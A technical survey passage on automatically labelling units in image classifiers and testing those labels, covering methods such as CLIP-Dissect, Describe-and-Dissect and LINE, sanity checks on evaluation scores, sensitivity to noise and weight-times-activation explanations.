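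Deleting units whose labels contain many adjectives or prepositions harmed a ResNet-18 more than deleting random units did. This suggests that units for attributes ("red") and relations ("on top of"), which a vocabulary of nouns would describe badly, are important to the network.

### Comparing activations with words

MILAN needs no outlines, but someone had to pay for 60,000 descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, managed without either. CLIP converts an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption similar. Multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how well they match. CLIP-Dissect uses this in three steps:

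1. Score every probe image against every candidate word. The result is a table with one row per image and one column per word.
2. Run the same images through the classifier and average the unit's activation map, which gives one number per image.
3. Find the word whose column best agrees with these numbers, and make it the unit's label.

The probe images need no labels, and changing the vocabulary only requires editing a text file. With the 20,000 most common English words, the method labelled all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in about four minutes. Network Dissection took over four hours on the same hardware.

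Much depends on how one measures agreement in the third step. Cosine similarity, the obvious choice, worked badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that don't activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng got the best results from a version of mutual information. They use the 100 images that activate the unit most and give each a probability $p_x$ of truly belonging to the unit's concept, which falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. The score of a word $t$ is

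$$\sum_x \log\bigl(1 - p_x + p_x\,P(t \mid x)\bigr) - \log P(t),$$

where $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for image $x$, and $P(t)$ measures how well the word fits the layer's units on average. The term $1 - p_x$ limits the damage from odd images. If the top image doesn't fit the word at all, the word loses at most 6.2 points, and for the hundredth image it loses at most 3.5. Without that limit, one strange picture among the hundred could rule out the right word.

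CLIP-Dissect can't distinguish a unit that responds to wheels from one that responds to the road under them, because the average in its second step discards where in the image the unit was active, and CLIP also scores whole photographs. The weighted sums of concepts described earlier have the same limitation.

Oikarinen and Weng call this the main limitation of their method, and it appears in early layers. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, a unit that seems to detect blue received the label "underwater", though people who described the unit also associated it with water. A unit for stripes received "zebra", and the method missed that another unit responds to white backgrounds. An explanation that used these labels could mention a zebra when a photograph shows a bicycle behind railings, because the railings look like stripes.

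CLIP-Dissect can also label a unit with something absent from the probe images. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, using a set of small pictures without any dogs or birds. It found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units, in one case from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is useful when the probe images have gaps, but it means a label can name something nobody has seen the unit respond to.

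Another finding poses a slight problem for explanations. In the ResNet-50, a unit with a large weight for a class tends to have a label similar to the class name. The correlation between weight and similarity is weak over all two million weights (0.12) but rises to 0.26 for the 50,000 largest. If the units that matter most for bicycles are themselves labelled "bicycle", an explanation that lists their labels only repeats the class name.

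Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, returned to using location within the image. They covered small areas of each top image in turn to find the region that the unit responded to. For the vocabulary, they asked GPT-3 which features help to recognise each class, and then used CLIP to choose the phrase that best matched the regions. One unit in a vision transformer was labelled "a clock face with numbers or markings". Another was labelled "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado", and switching it off reduced accuracy on the guacamole class by 84%.

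Zhao and colleagues built the list from phrases that a language model considers good reasons for choosing some class, so these labels would read very well in an explanation even when they were wrong. If a unit responded to bike racks and the list had no phrase for them, the closest match might be a feature of bicycles, and the explanation would still sound right.

### Captions, a summary and generated images

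Describe-and-Dissect, which appeared in 2024 and in a journal the year after, needs no list at all. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, assembled it from existing models. It works as follows:

1. Cut out the regions of the top images where the unit is most active, and add these crops to the probe images.
2. Write a caption for each image or crop that activates the unit most, using the captioning model BLIP. Then have the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo propose five short phrases that summarise what most of the captions share.
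3. Generate ten pictures for each phrase with Stable Diffusion, run all 50 through the classifier, and rank them by how strongly they activate the unit.

For the invented wheel unit, the five phrases might include "bicycle wheel", "parked bicycle" and "city street". If all the top images show bicycles parked in streets, choosing between these phrases requires the generated pictures as well as the captions. A generated picture of an empty street, for example, should leave the unit inactive.

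Bai and colleagues order the five phrases by the ranks of their best pictures and give them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in that order. To get the final score, they multiply each phrase's points by the average CLIP similarity between its pictures and the images that originally activated the unit.

The second factor can reverse a correct ranking by the first. Suppose "bicycle wheel" gets four points and "parked bicycle" three, but the generated pictures of parked bicycles look more like the original photographs, with a similarity of 0.85 compared with 0.60. The scores are then 4 × 0.60 = 2.40 and 3 × 0.85 = 2.55, so the worse label is chosen. Anything the generated pictures share with the original images raises the similarity, including the coincidences that the generated pictures were supposed to expose. Volunteers rated labels chosen with and without this factor about equally, although anyone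 who judges a label by the top images sees the same coincidences.

Cropping restores the location that CLIP-Dissect discards, but a tiny crop can be unrecognisable, and BLIP will caption it anyway, so Bai and colleagues keep the whole images as well. For one early unit, they report that the crops alone suggested "blue", while the whole images suggested "aquatic", and they count this as an improvement. Oikarinen and Weng counted "underwater" as a mistake for a similar unit. One could settle such cases by testing whether the unit responds to blue objects on land.

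### When the label comes from the describing model

Bai and colleagues' prompt to GPT-3.5 contained two worked examples, one of which had the answer "red-themed scenes". Describe-and-Dissect then gave units in a ResNet-50 labels such as "blue-themed oceanic scenes", "dark-themed imagery", "green-themed imagery" and "yellow-themed flora and patterns". The units may well respond to these colours, but the wording looks very much as if it was copied from the prompt. Using these labels in an explanation would mean describing a lawn as "green-themed imagery", a phrase few people would use.

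Bai and colleagues studied a ResNet-50 that classifies satellite images into ten kinds of land, such as forest and pasture. In one late layer, 41.65% of the units had the label "fishing", but removing all of them did not change the accuracy for any of the ten classes. Removing the units labelled "pink" or "purple", which make up 29.74% of the layer, reduced average accuracy from 95.26% to 24.33%.

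Bai and colleagues conclude that the fishing units are irrelevant to the task. The exact match in all ten classes suggests that the units are simply never active on satellite images, and they may not be active on any images. If a unit's activation is zero for every probe image, its "top" images are just the ones the program lists first. The probe images included ImageNet, whose first class is the tench, a fish that people mostly photograph in the hands of whoever caught it. This is a guess, but it would explain why hundreds of units share such an unlikely label. Neither the captions nor the summary indicated that the units might be inactive.

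Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, check whether each unit is worth labelling. They divide the 99th percentile of the unit's activations by the median and drop units with a ratio below 10. A low ratio means that the top images activate the unit little more than ordinary ones do.

For the remaining units, the method crops the active regions from the top 20 images and groups crops that look alike. CLIP picks two phrases from a list for each group, so a unit that responds to both wheels and plates can get labels for both. The method then generates pictures for every phrase, measures how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the probe images do, and discards phrases that score below the average. For one unit in a ResNet-18, 26% of the pictures generated for "small round beards" activated the unit, compared with 98% for "curly dense coat", so the method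 kept only the second phrase.

For an explanation, leaving a unit unlabeled is better than giving it a false label. But passing the check shows only that pictures matching the label activate the unit, not that the label covers everything that does. For example, "racing-bike wheel" would pass for a unit that responds to wheels in general, but it would be false for a photograph of a child's tricycle.

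### Proposing and revising labels in a loop

Describe-and-Dissect proposes its five phrases only once. If the right one isn't among them, testing them with generated pictures can only identify the least bad. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the results of its earlier proposals and has it propose again.

LINE keeps a list of scored phrases for each unit. The list starts with the five ImageNet class names that activate the unit most and five random ones. In each round, the language model Llama 3.1 8B generates a new phrase based on the list. If "strawberry" and "cherry" have high scores, for example, the new phrase may be "red fruit". An image generator then produces five pictures of the new phrase, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the phrase's score. After ten rounds, the language model generates one more phrase that summarises the best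 three, and the phrase with the highest score becomes the label.

For unit 1255 of one network, the initial names included "pool table" and "dumbbell". Later rounds produced "weightlifting", which activated the unit more. The summary phrase, "table-based exercise", scored lower. On average, about a quarter of the final labels came from the language model and the rest from the initial class names. When Zaigrajew and colleagues doubled the number of rounds to 20, the scores kept improving until about the fifteenth.

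LINE needs only the unit's activations, not captions or crops. Zaigrajew and colleagues are generally sceptical of cropping. They attribute vague Describe-and-Dissect labels, such as "various perched creatures", to misleading crops that leave the captioning model little to describe. Ji and colleagues, however, crop images to remove irrelevant background. Both concerns seem reasonable, and the better choice may depend on whether a unit responds to a small object or a whole scene.

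The loop also introduces a bias, because it searches for whatever activates the unit most. If the wheel unit responds slightly more to wheels than to plates, the proposals may all end up describing wheels, and the label will omit plates. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this problem for polysemantic units. The scoreboard partly remedies it by keeping every phrase with its score. Someone explaining a photograph of a dinner table could check the scoreboard for "plate" before writing that the picture contains a wheel.

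The search can also start too far from a good label. LINE found no good label for a unit associated with graduation clothes, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to unsuitable initial class names. The method also works poorly when the image generator can't draw a proposed phrase, such as the abstract "weighted axis".

### Similar images that leave the unit inactive

All these methods start with inputs that activate the unit. If the top images happen to share an incidental feature, that feature can end up in the label. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the top images contain a cat, and "cat" is a natural label for them.

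To address this, the method pairs each top image with a counterexample, the most similar probe image on which the unit's activation is below its average. If the top image shows a cat in a carton, the counterexample might show a cat on a sofa. Whatever the two images share can't be what activates the unit. An earlier method, FALCON, used the same idea by deleting words that fitted both sets of images, but deleting a word is crude when the word is partly right.

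Bouanani and colleagues show a vision-language model a unit's top images and their paired partners, and ask what appears in the first set but not in the second. For one unit whose top images showed women in various settings, the partners mostly showed men, and the proposed labels changed from human activities to women. The labels also became less repetitive. Of 600 labels for 200 units, 529 were distinct, compared with 390 when the model saw only the top images.

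They also subtract the shared content directly from the embeddings. Let $\phi^+$ be the embedding of a top image and $\phi^-$ that of its partner, both scaled to length 1. The adjusted embedding is

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,(\phi^+ \cdot \phi^-)\,\phi^-,$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. The method adds up the adjusted embeddings of all the pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the unit more, and picks the phrase whose embedding matches the total best.

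A simplified example has embeddings of only two numbers, one for "wheel" and one for "street". A photograph of a bicycle in a street has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so "street" would be the better match. Its partner, a street without a bicycle, has the embedding (0, 1). The product of the two is 0.8, and with $\gamma = 1$ the adjusted embedding is

$$(0.6,\ 0.8) - 0.8 \times (0,\ 1) = (0.6,\ 0).$$

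Now only "wheel" matches. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the result is (0.6, 0.4), and "wheel" still wins.

For one real unit, nearly all the top images contained spiders, and methods using only those images labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The partner images had spiders and insects but no webs, so the subtraction led to the label "spider web". Pictures generated for "spider web" activated the unit strongly, but those for "spider" did not. One of the original top images also showed a web without a spider.

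Subtracting too much can remove the concept itself. Another unit responded to elephants, and other methods labelled it correctly. Its partner images showed other animals in the same habitat, so the subtraction removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, and the label became "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the label was "African elephant".

The risk is greatest when all the probe images look alike. In photographs of skin lesions, the top images and their partners had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves an embedding of length only $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$, and much of what it removes is useful. Full subtraction did worse than the milder version on these photographs.

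The method also cannot separate things that always occur together in the probe images. If every bicycle wheel in those images is attached to a bicycle with handlebars, no partner image will show one without the other. Generated pictures may not help, because an image generator asked for a "bicycle wheel" may well draw the whole bicycle. A handlebar unit would then be active on those pictures and could keep the label "bicycle wheel".

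Generated pictures could also lead the method to discard a correct label. Ji and colleagues tried their check on a network trained on satellite images and found that the generated pictures differed visibly from real ones in perspective and texture. A unit that responds to forests seen from above could stay inactive on such pictures.

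## Testing whether a unit's label is right

A label can fail in two ways. The unit may stay inactive on images that show the concept, or it may fire on images that don't. Most of the common tests detect only one of these failures, so a labelling method can score highly on one test and poorly on another.

### Precision and recall of a label

Suppose 1,000 probe images include 100 with bicycle wheels, 150 with only other wheels (such as those of cars and prams), and 750 without wheels. One unit, labelled "wheel", fires only on bicycle wheels. Another, labelled "bicycle wheel", fires on all wheels.

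| | "Wheel", for the unit that fires only on bicycle wheels | "Bicycle wheel", for the unit that fires on all wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present, unit fires | 100 | 100 |
| Concept present, unit inactive | 150 | 0 |
| Concept absent, unit fires | 0 | 150 |
| Concept absent, unit inactive | 750 | 750 |
| Precision | 100/100 = 100% | 100/250 = 40% |
| Recall | 100/250 = 40% | 100/100 = 100% |

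Precision is the share of the unit's activating images that show the concept. Recall is the share of images showing the concept that activate the unit. These definitions treat the unit as a detector of the concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) swaps the two terms because it treats the label as a prediction of when the unit will fire.

In an explanation, a label's precision determines how often the label is true. If the bicycle-wheel unit is labelled "wheel", the label is true whenever the unit fires, but a reader would wrongly expect the unit to respond to cars too. The label "bicycle wheel" is false for 60% of the images that activate the all-wheels unit, including every photograph of a pram.

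But precision isn't enough, because a label can score highly just by being vague. "Object" would have a precision of 100% for both units. A useful test has to penalise both kinds of error, as IoU does. The IoU is 100/250 = 0.4 for each of the labels in the table.

### What raters of the top images can't see

The most common test is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. This measures precision, and only for the top images.

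Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit for pets activates on the dogs and the cat but not on the other animals. Raters who see only the three pictures that activate the unit would accept "animal" as readily as "pet", since both labels fit. They would also need to see the other three pictures, and know that the unit is inactive on them, to notice that "animal" is too general.

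The test also leaves out the unit's behaviour at lower activations. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, object that the top images may not represent the unit's overall behaviour. Oikarinen and Weng's ResNet-50 measurements support this, since the top images accounted for very little of a unit's total effect.

Describe-and-Dissect labels a unit by summarising captions of its top images. Bai and colleagues compared it with Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, and found that people picked its labels as the best description more than twice as often as those of the strongest competitor. This is good evidence that the labels describe the top images well, which is also what the method is designed to do.

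One partial remedy is to show raters some images that barely activate the unit. A rater who sees a bear among them has a reason to reject the label "animal". According to Kopf and colleagues, the study that introduced FALCON used this method.

### Agreement with human-written labels

Another test compares a method's labels with descriptions that people wrote. These descriptions usually come from MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset that Hernandez and colleagues collected to train MILAN. A program scores how similar the two texts are in meaning, so "tyre" can get credit where a person wrote "wheel".

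Bai and colleagues found that labelling every unit "depictions" scored higher than real labelling methods on these data. This is probably because such a general word is slightly similar to almost any description of a picture, while a specific label that doesn't match the annotator's wording is similar to very few. Using the same label for every unit gives no information about any of them, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a method works.

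Oikarinen and colleagues make the more basic objection that the test assumes each unit has one correct description. This is doubtful for a polysemantic unit or one that responds to a graphical pattern with no everyday name. The human descriptions were also based on the images that activated each unit most, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that a label fits the rest of the unit's activity.

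Researchers also test labeling methods on a classifier's output units, whose correct labels they know, but a method that labels output units well may do worse on hidden units.

### Predicting the activations from the label

If a label is right, someone who knows it should be able to predict when the unit will fire. Researchers call this test simulation. Oikarinen and Weng adapted it from work on language models. A vision-language model, SigLIP, estimates the probability that the label applies to each of thousands of images that played no part in choosing it. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the unit's real activations:

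$$\rho = \frac{1}{n} \sum_x \hat{s}(x)\, \hat{a}(x)$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, and $\hat{s}(x)$ and $\hat{a}(x)$ are the predicted and real activations for image $x$, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0. The score falls when a label predicts activity where the unit is inactive, or no activity where it is active. For example, the label "bicycle wheel" would wrongly predict no activity on cars for the unit that responds to all wheels.

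The model that makes the predictions should not be the one that produced the labels. A model that mistakes prams for bicycles would make the same mistake in both steps, and the label would score too high.

These are the average correlations for units near the end of four networks. Network Dissection and MILAN need activation maps, so they have no scores for the two transformers.

| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sums of concepts |
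|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (objects) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (scenes) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 (objects) | – | – | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 (objects) | – | – | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Oikarinen and Weng's own method, the weighted sums, does much better than the other methods. The comparison favours it, because each sum can contain up to ten concepts while the other methods supply a single word or phrase. Oikarinen and Weng also choose the weights to predict activations, which is what the test measures. The labels and the predictions came from different versions of SigLIP, but the two versions probably share some mistakes. When Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with a model from another family, the advantage remained.

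They also ran a stricter version, which replaces the unit's activation with the predicted one, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the classification error changes. A score of 1 means the prediction is a perfect substitute for the unit, and 0 means it is no better than always using the unit's average activation. In the ResNet-50, the weighted sums scored 0.073, CLIP-Dissect 0.022, Network Dissection 0.017 and MILAN 0.014.

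These scores are very low, so the labels capture little of what the network gets from a typical unit. However, the average covers all images, and most images activate a given unit only weakly.

### Generating pictures of the label

To test a label with CoSy (Concept Synthesis), Kopf and colleagues use the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make pictures of what the label describes. They run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the classifier, then compare the unit's activations on the two sets.

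The test uses two scores. The ranking score, AUC, is the share of pairs of one generated and one control picture in which the generated picture activates the unit more. The mean activation difference is the average activation on generated pictures minus the average on control pictures, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. Neither score needs outlines or human raters, and the label can be any text.

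The method works only if the generated pictures are good enough, so Kopf and colleagues checked it on output units. Pictures of the correct class had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in all four networks they tried, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for pictures of randomly chosen classes. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class.

They then compared three methods on 50 hidden units from each of six networks. Average AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, which ranks images, and from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect. INVERT scored higher in four networks, CLIP-Dissect scored higher in one, and they tied in the other. INVERT has an advantage on this measure because it also chooses its labels by AUC, though on real photographs. On mean activation difference, CLIP-Dissect scored higher in five of the six networks.

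MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65 on CoSy, which is close to guessing, partly because an image generator can hardly draw MILAN's vaguest labels, such as "white areas" or "nothing". A low score can therefore mean that a label is wrong or only that it is hard to illustrate. The same ambiguity affects early layers, where units respond to simple patterns and all the methods scored lower.

CoSy mainly measures recall, so it can miss labels that are too narrow, which is the opposite of the error raters miss. Pictures generated for "bicycle wheel" would all activate the all-wheels unit, so that label would score about as well as "wheel". The label "wheel" can also get a nearly perfect score for a unit that responds to both wheels and dinner plates.

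### Sanity checks on the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the tests themselves. They reasoned that if a label fits a unit, deliberately damaging the record of which images show the concept should lower its score. They did this in two ways:

- **Missing labels:** remove the concept from a random half of the images that have it. This imitates a label that is too specific.
- **Extra labels:** add the concept to random other images until twice as many have it. This imitates a label that is too general.

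They applied both checks to 18 scores, using units from vision and language models and ideal simulated units. A score passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in every version of the checks. For some widely used scores, the table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

| Score | Example of its use | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | simulation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
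| IoU | Network Dissection | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Precision on the top images | human raters | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| AUC | INVERT, CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| Mean activation difference | CoSy | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Correlation on top images plus a random sample | language models | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Accuracy | networks trained to predict concepts | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |

Only three other scores passed: cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 combines precision and recall into one number and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

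Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Take a unit that fires equally strongly on ten of 10,000 images, exactly the ten that show its concept. The AUC is 1. Now remove the concept from the record of five of them. Each of the five remaining images still activates the unit more than 9,990 of the other images do, and it ties with the five whose labels are gone. With a tie counted as half,

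$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{9{,}990 + 2.5}{9{,}995} \approx 0.99975.$$

The score barely changes even though the damaged label misses half of what activates the unit, whereas IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. A single ImageNet class makes up one image in a thousand, so it is normal for a concept to be this rare.

A score can pass these checks and still be poor, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose function they knew, such as output units. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked highest, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best, at 0.88. IoU reached 0.81, CoSy's version of AUC 0.76, the mean activation difference 0.70 and precision on the top images 0.67. They suggest that correlation beats IoU because it uses the full range of activations, while IoU only uses whether the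 unit is active.

These results support Network Dissection's choice of IoU, but not its cut-off of 0.04, which wasn't tested. They also show a problem with CoSy, which treats all the control photographs as lacking the concept when some will contain it. Generating better pictures won't solve this. Because the concept's labels are incomplete, as in the missing-labels check, CoSy needs a score that missing labels don't affect. Such a score also fails to detect when a unit's label is too specific.

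Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining two tests. The first uses generated pictures of the concept to measure how often it activates the unit. In the second, raters or a vision-language model judge how often real images that activate the unit show the concept. If a unit responds to all wheels, the label "bicycle wheel" would do well on the first test but fail the second, because many of the real images would show other kinds of wheels.

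### How the methods compare in 2026

Two comparisons from 2026 cover most of the recent methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE, which revises its labels in a loop, against three competitors on 100 units from each of six networks. These are the averages:

| Test | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSy, AUC | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| CoSy, mean activation difference | 3.71 | 2.74 | 1.81 | 2.06 |
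| Simulation, correlation | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

LINE leads on all three, by a large margin on CoSy. But LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the unit strongly, and CoSy gives high scores to such labels. Both also use the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different generator, its CoSy scores dropped but stayed above the competitors'. They acknowledge that neither CoSy score passes the sanity checks, which is why they added the simulation test.

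LINE's lead over Describe-and-Dissect on simulation is doubtful, because a bug in Describe-and-Dissect's original code affected its results on the two transformers. On the other four networks, Describe-and-Dissect averages 0.058 and LINE 0.056. Describe-and-Dissect is clearly ahead on the two networks trained on scenes and behind on the two trained on objects.

Bouanani and colleagues tested Contrastive Semantic Projection, which takes the images that activate a unit most and subtracts what they share with similar images that leave it inactive. They used 200 units from each of two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders. The table shows the averages when every method could choose from the same enlarged vocabulary, which included phrases a vision-language model proposed after seeing both sets of images.

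| Test | Contrastive Semantic Projection | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Weighted sums of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on generated pictures, as a share of the unit's maximum | 45% | 43% | 40% | 40% |
| AUC, generated pictures against random photographs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Simulation, correlation | 0.257 | 0.251 | 0.248 | 0.283 |

The subtraction helps most with finding labels whose pictures activate the unit. The differences in AUC are too small to be informative, given reported standard errors of around 0.07. Weighted sums again do best on simulation, but by a much smaller margin than in the 2024 comparison. One likely reason is that this evaluation scores only one label per unit, so the method can't benefit from combining ten concepts.

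The choice of candidate labels mattered about as much as the labeling method. Adding phrases from the vision-language model to the class names raised activation on generated pictures by about 10% on average. In a network for skin lesions, CLIP-Dissect was the best method when the only candidates were eight diagnoses, but the milder form of Contrastive Semantic Projection outperformed it with the larger vocabulary.

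The two studies don't show which method is best overall, partly because neither tests the new method that the other introduces. Scores can't be compared across the papers either, because the networks, the choice of units and the details of the calculation all differ. CLIP-Dissect's average correlation is 0.024 in one study and about 0.25 in the other, a tenfold gap that is much larger than any difference between methods within either study.

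All the methods still predict activations poorly. Even a correlation of 0.283 explains only about 8% of the variation in a unit's activity. For someone using a label in an explanation, testing that label matters more than the choice of method, including on images that activate the unit but were not used to name it.

Editing a photograph is another way to test a single label. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove the labelled object and keep the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another reduced the activations of the units with those labels to nearly zero. This is more direct than comparing different pictures, because the background stays roughly the same. But the generator sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves visible traces, and then it is unclear whether the problem is the label or the edit.

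### Different probe images, different labels

A label can pass a test on one set of photographs and fail on another. For example, unit 384 in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues was labelled "bicycle" with the Pascal images and "washer" with the ADE images. The unit's score for "bicycle" must have been less than a quarter as high with ADE as with Pascal.

Some of the disagreements are harmless. Unit 9's label changed from "plant" to "potted plant", and unit 435's changed from "runway" to "airplane", and runways and airplanes tend to appear together. Unit 257's two labels, "tent" and "bus", are less obviously related.

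Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the labels disagree because such units are polysemantic and each collection revealed one of their concepts. They conclude that this doesn't explain the disagreement. Of the 69 units with very different labels in their appendix, only seven scored above 0.04 for both labels on the same images.

Checking a label by its IoU is less reliable than it looks, because IoU depends on how much of the dataset the concept covers. Suppose a unit responds to both pool tables and horses. In a dataset with hardly any horses, "horse" will get a low score even if those few horses activate the unit strongly. Looking at the unit's activations on the horse pictures would be a better check.

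The images in the collections also look different. Pascal images of bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE images show the whole room. To measure how much each collection differed from the classifier's training images, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's last layer to reproduce the network's own predictions on the probe images. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE and 63.7% with Pascal. The ADE labels are therefore probably safer for this classifier, although even ADE is a fairly poor match for its training images.

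### Small changes to the probe images

*Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) shows that adding imperceptible random noise to the probe images can change a unit's label. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, this changed 29% of MILAN's labels and 6% of Network Dissection's. Increasing the standard deviation to 0.05, which was still invisible, raised the figures to 42% and 18%. Network Dissection's labels for earlier layers hardly changed.

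Some of the label changes counted for MILAN would do little harm. Srivastava and colleagues counted a label as changed if its similarity to the old one was 0.642 or below, a threshold they chose by judging 500 pairs by hand. Under this rule, "plants" and "green grass" are different labels, and so are "birds" and "human faces". Network Dissection picks labels from a fixed list, so any different word counts as a change, even a near-synonym.

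They also designed changes to produce wrong labels. To make a bus unit look like a bed unit, for example, they adjusted pixels so that buses activated the unit less and beds activated it more. Altering 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images, with no pixel changing by more than 3/255, changed Network Dissection's label from "bus" to "bed", with a respectable IoU of 0.17.

Changing fewer than 10% of the images by up to 4/255 altered 96% of the labels in the VGG-16's last convolutional layer and 99% in the last stage of a ResNet-50, when any wrong label counted as a success. Producing a particular wrong label was harder, and succeeded for 57% of the VGG-16 units with changes of up to 6/255. Labels for colours and textures were more robust than those for objects and parts.

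The unit did fire on the altered beds, so the label correctly described its behaviour on those images. The danger is that someone may trust probe images from a party with something to hide. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an auditor who looks for units that respond to skin colour, using images that the developer supplied. Checking the classifier's accuracy on those images would reveal little, since accuracy fell by less than 2% in their test. The auditor would have a better chance of noticing the manipulation by repeating the labelling on independently collected photographs.

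Random noise is the more relevant problem when nobody is trying to corrupt the labels. A label that changes under invisible noise probably scored only slightly higher than the next-best label, so adding noise and labelling again is an easy way to find doubtful labels. In response to these results, Oikarinen and Weng said they hoped that labels for a unit's whole range of activations would be harder to corrupt than labels for the top images alone, but they did not test this.

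## Measuring how much each unit contributed to a classification

A unit can have a well-tested label and be strongly active on a photograph without being a reason for the classification. For example, a network that distinguishes bicycles from motorbikes may contain a unit that reliably detects pavement, but this doesn't help distinguish them because both vehicles stand on pavements. A unit's effect on the class score is easy to calculate in the last layer before the scores and much harder in earlier layers.

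### Weight times activation

In a pooling classifier, each unit contributes its weight for the class times its pooled activation, or $w_n^c F_n$ for unit $n$ and class $c$. These contributions add up to the class score, apart from a constant that many networks add for each class.

Suppose five units of a classifier are active on a photograph of a bicycle. Four have labels, but the fifth matched no concept well enough to get one. The classifier has no bias terms.

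| Unit | Activation | Bicycle weight | Contribution to "bicycle" | Motorbike weight | Contribution to "motorbike" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.70 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
| Handlebar | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.65 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| Pavement | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Unnamed | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Engine | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 1.2 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
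| Total | | | 6.50 | | 5.70 | 0.80 |

The wheel unit contributes most to the bicycle score. The engine unit, which is weakly active (perhaps because of the pedals and chain), lowers it.

In their extension of Network Dissection, Zhou, Bau and colleagues used these products to explain individual predictions. They trained a linear classifier to recognise human actions from the pooled activations of a ResNet-152 trained on scenes. For each picture, they ranked the labelled units by weight times activation for the predicted action, then marked the regions where the top units were active. The top units were labelled "person", "arm", "plate" and "potted plant" for a picture classified as gardening, and "person", "tree", "river" and "water" for one classified as fishing.

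The label "plate" seems unrelated to gardening. The calculation shows that the unit with this label raised the gardening score, but not that the picture contained a plate. The unit may also respond to other round things, such as the rim of a flowerpot. In another case, the classifier mistook a picture of gardening for one of someone cutting vegetables. The second unit on the list had responded to the ground as if it were a table, which helped to explain the mistake.

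Zhou and colleagues built these explanations only from units that Network Dissection had labelled. For the invented photograph, their list would be "wheel, handlebar, pavement" and would omit the unlabelled unit, which made the second-largest contribution. An explanation should at least include how much of the score came from unlabelled units.

### Why a bicycle and not a motorbike?

The classifier chose "bicycle" because the bicycle score was 6.5 and the motorbike score was 5.7. The wheel unit supplied only 0.15 of this 0.8 margin, since it contributed almost as much to the motorbike score. The unnamed unit added 1.5 to the margin, and the engine unit reduced it by 1.0.

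If bicycle and motorbike are the only two classes, the softmax turns the margin of 0.8 into a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$ for "bicycle".

| Unit switched off | Bicycle score | Motorbike score | Probability of "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.50 | 5.70 | 69% |
| Wheel | 3.80 | 3.15 | 66% |
| Unnamed | 4.75 | 5.45 | 33% |
| Engine | 6.90 | 5.10 | 86% |

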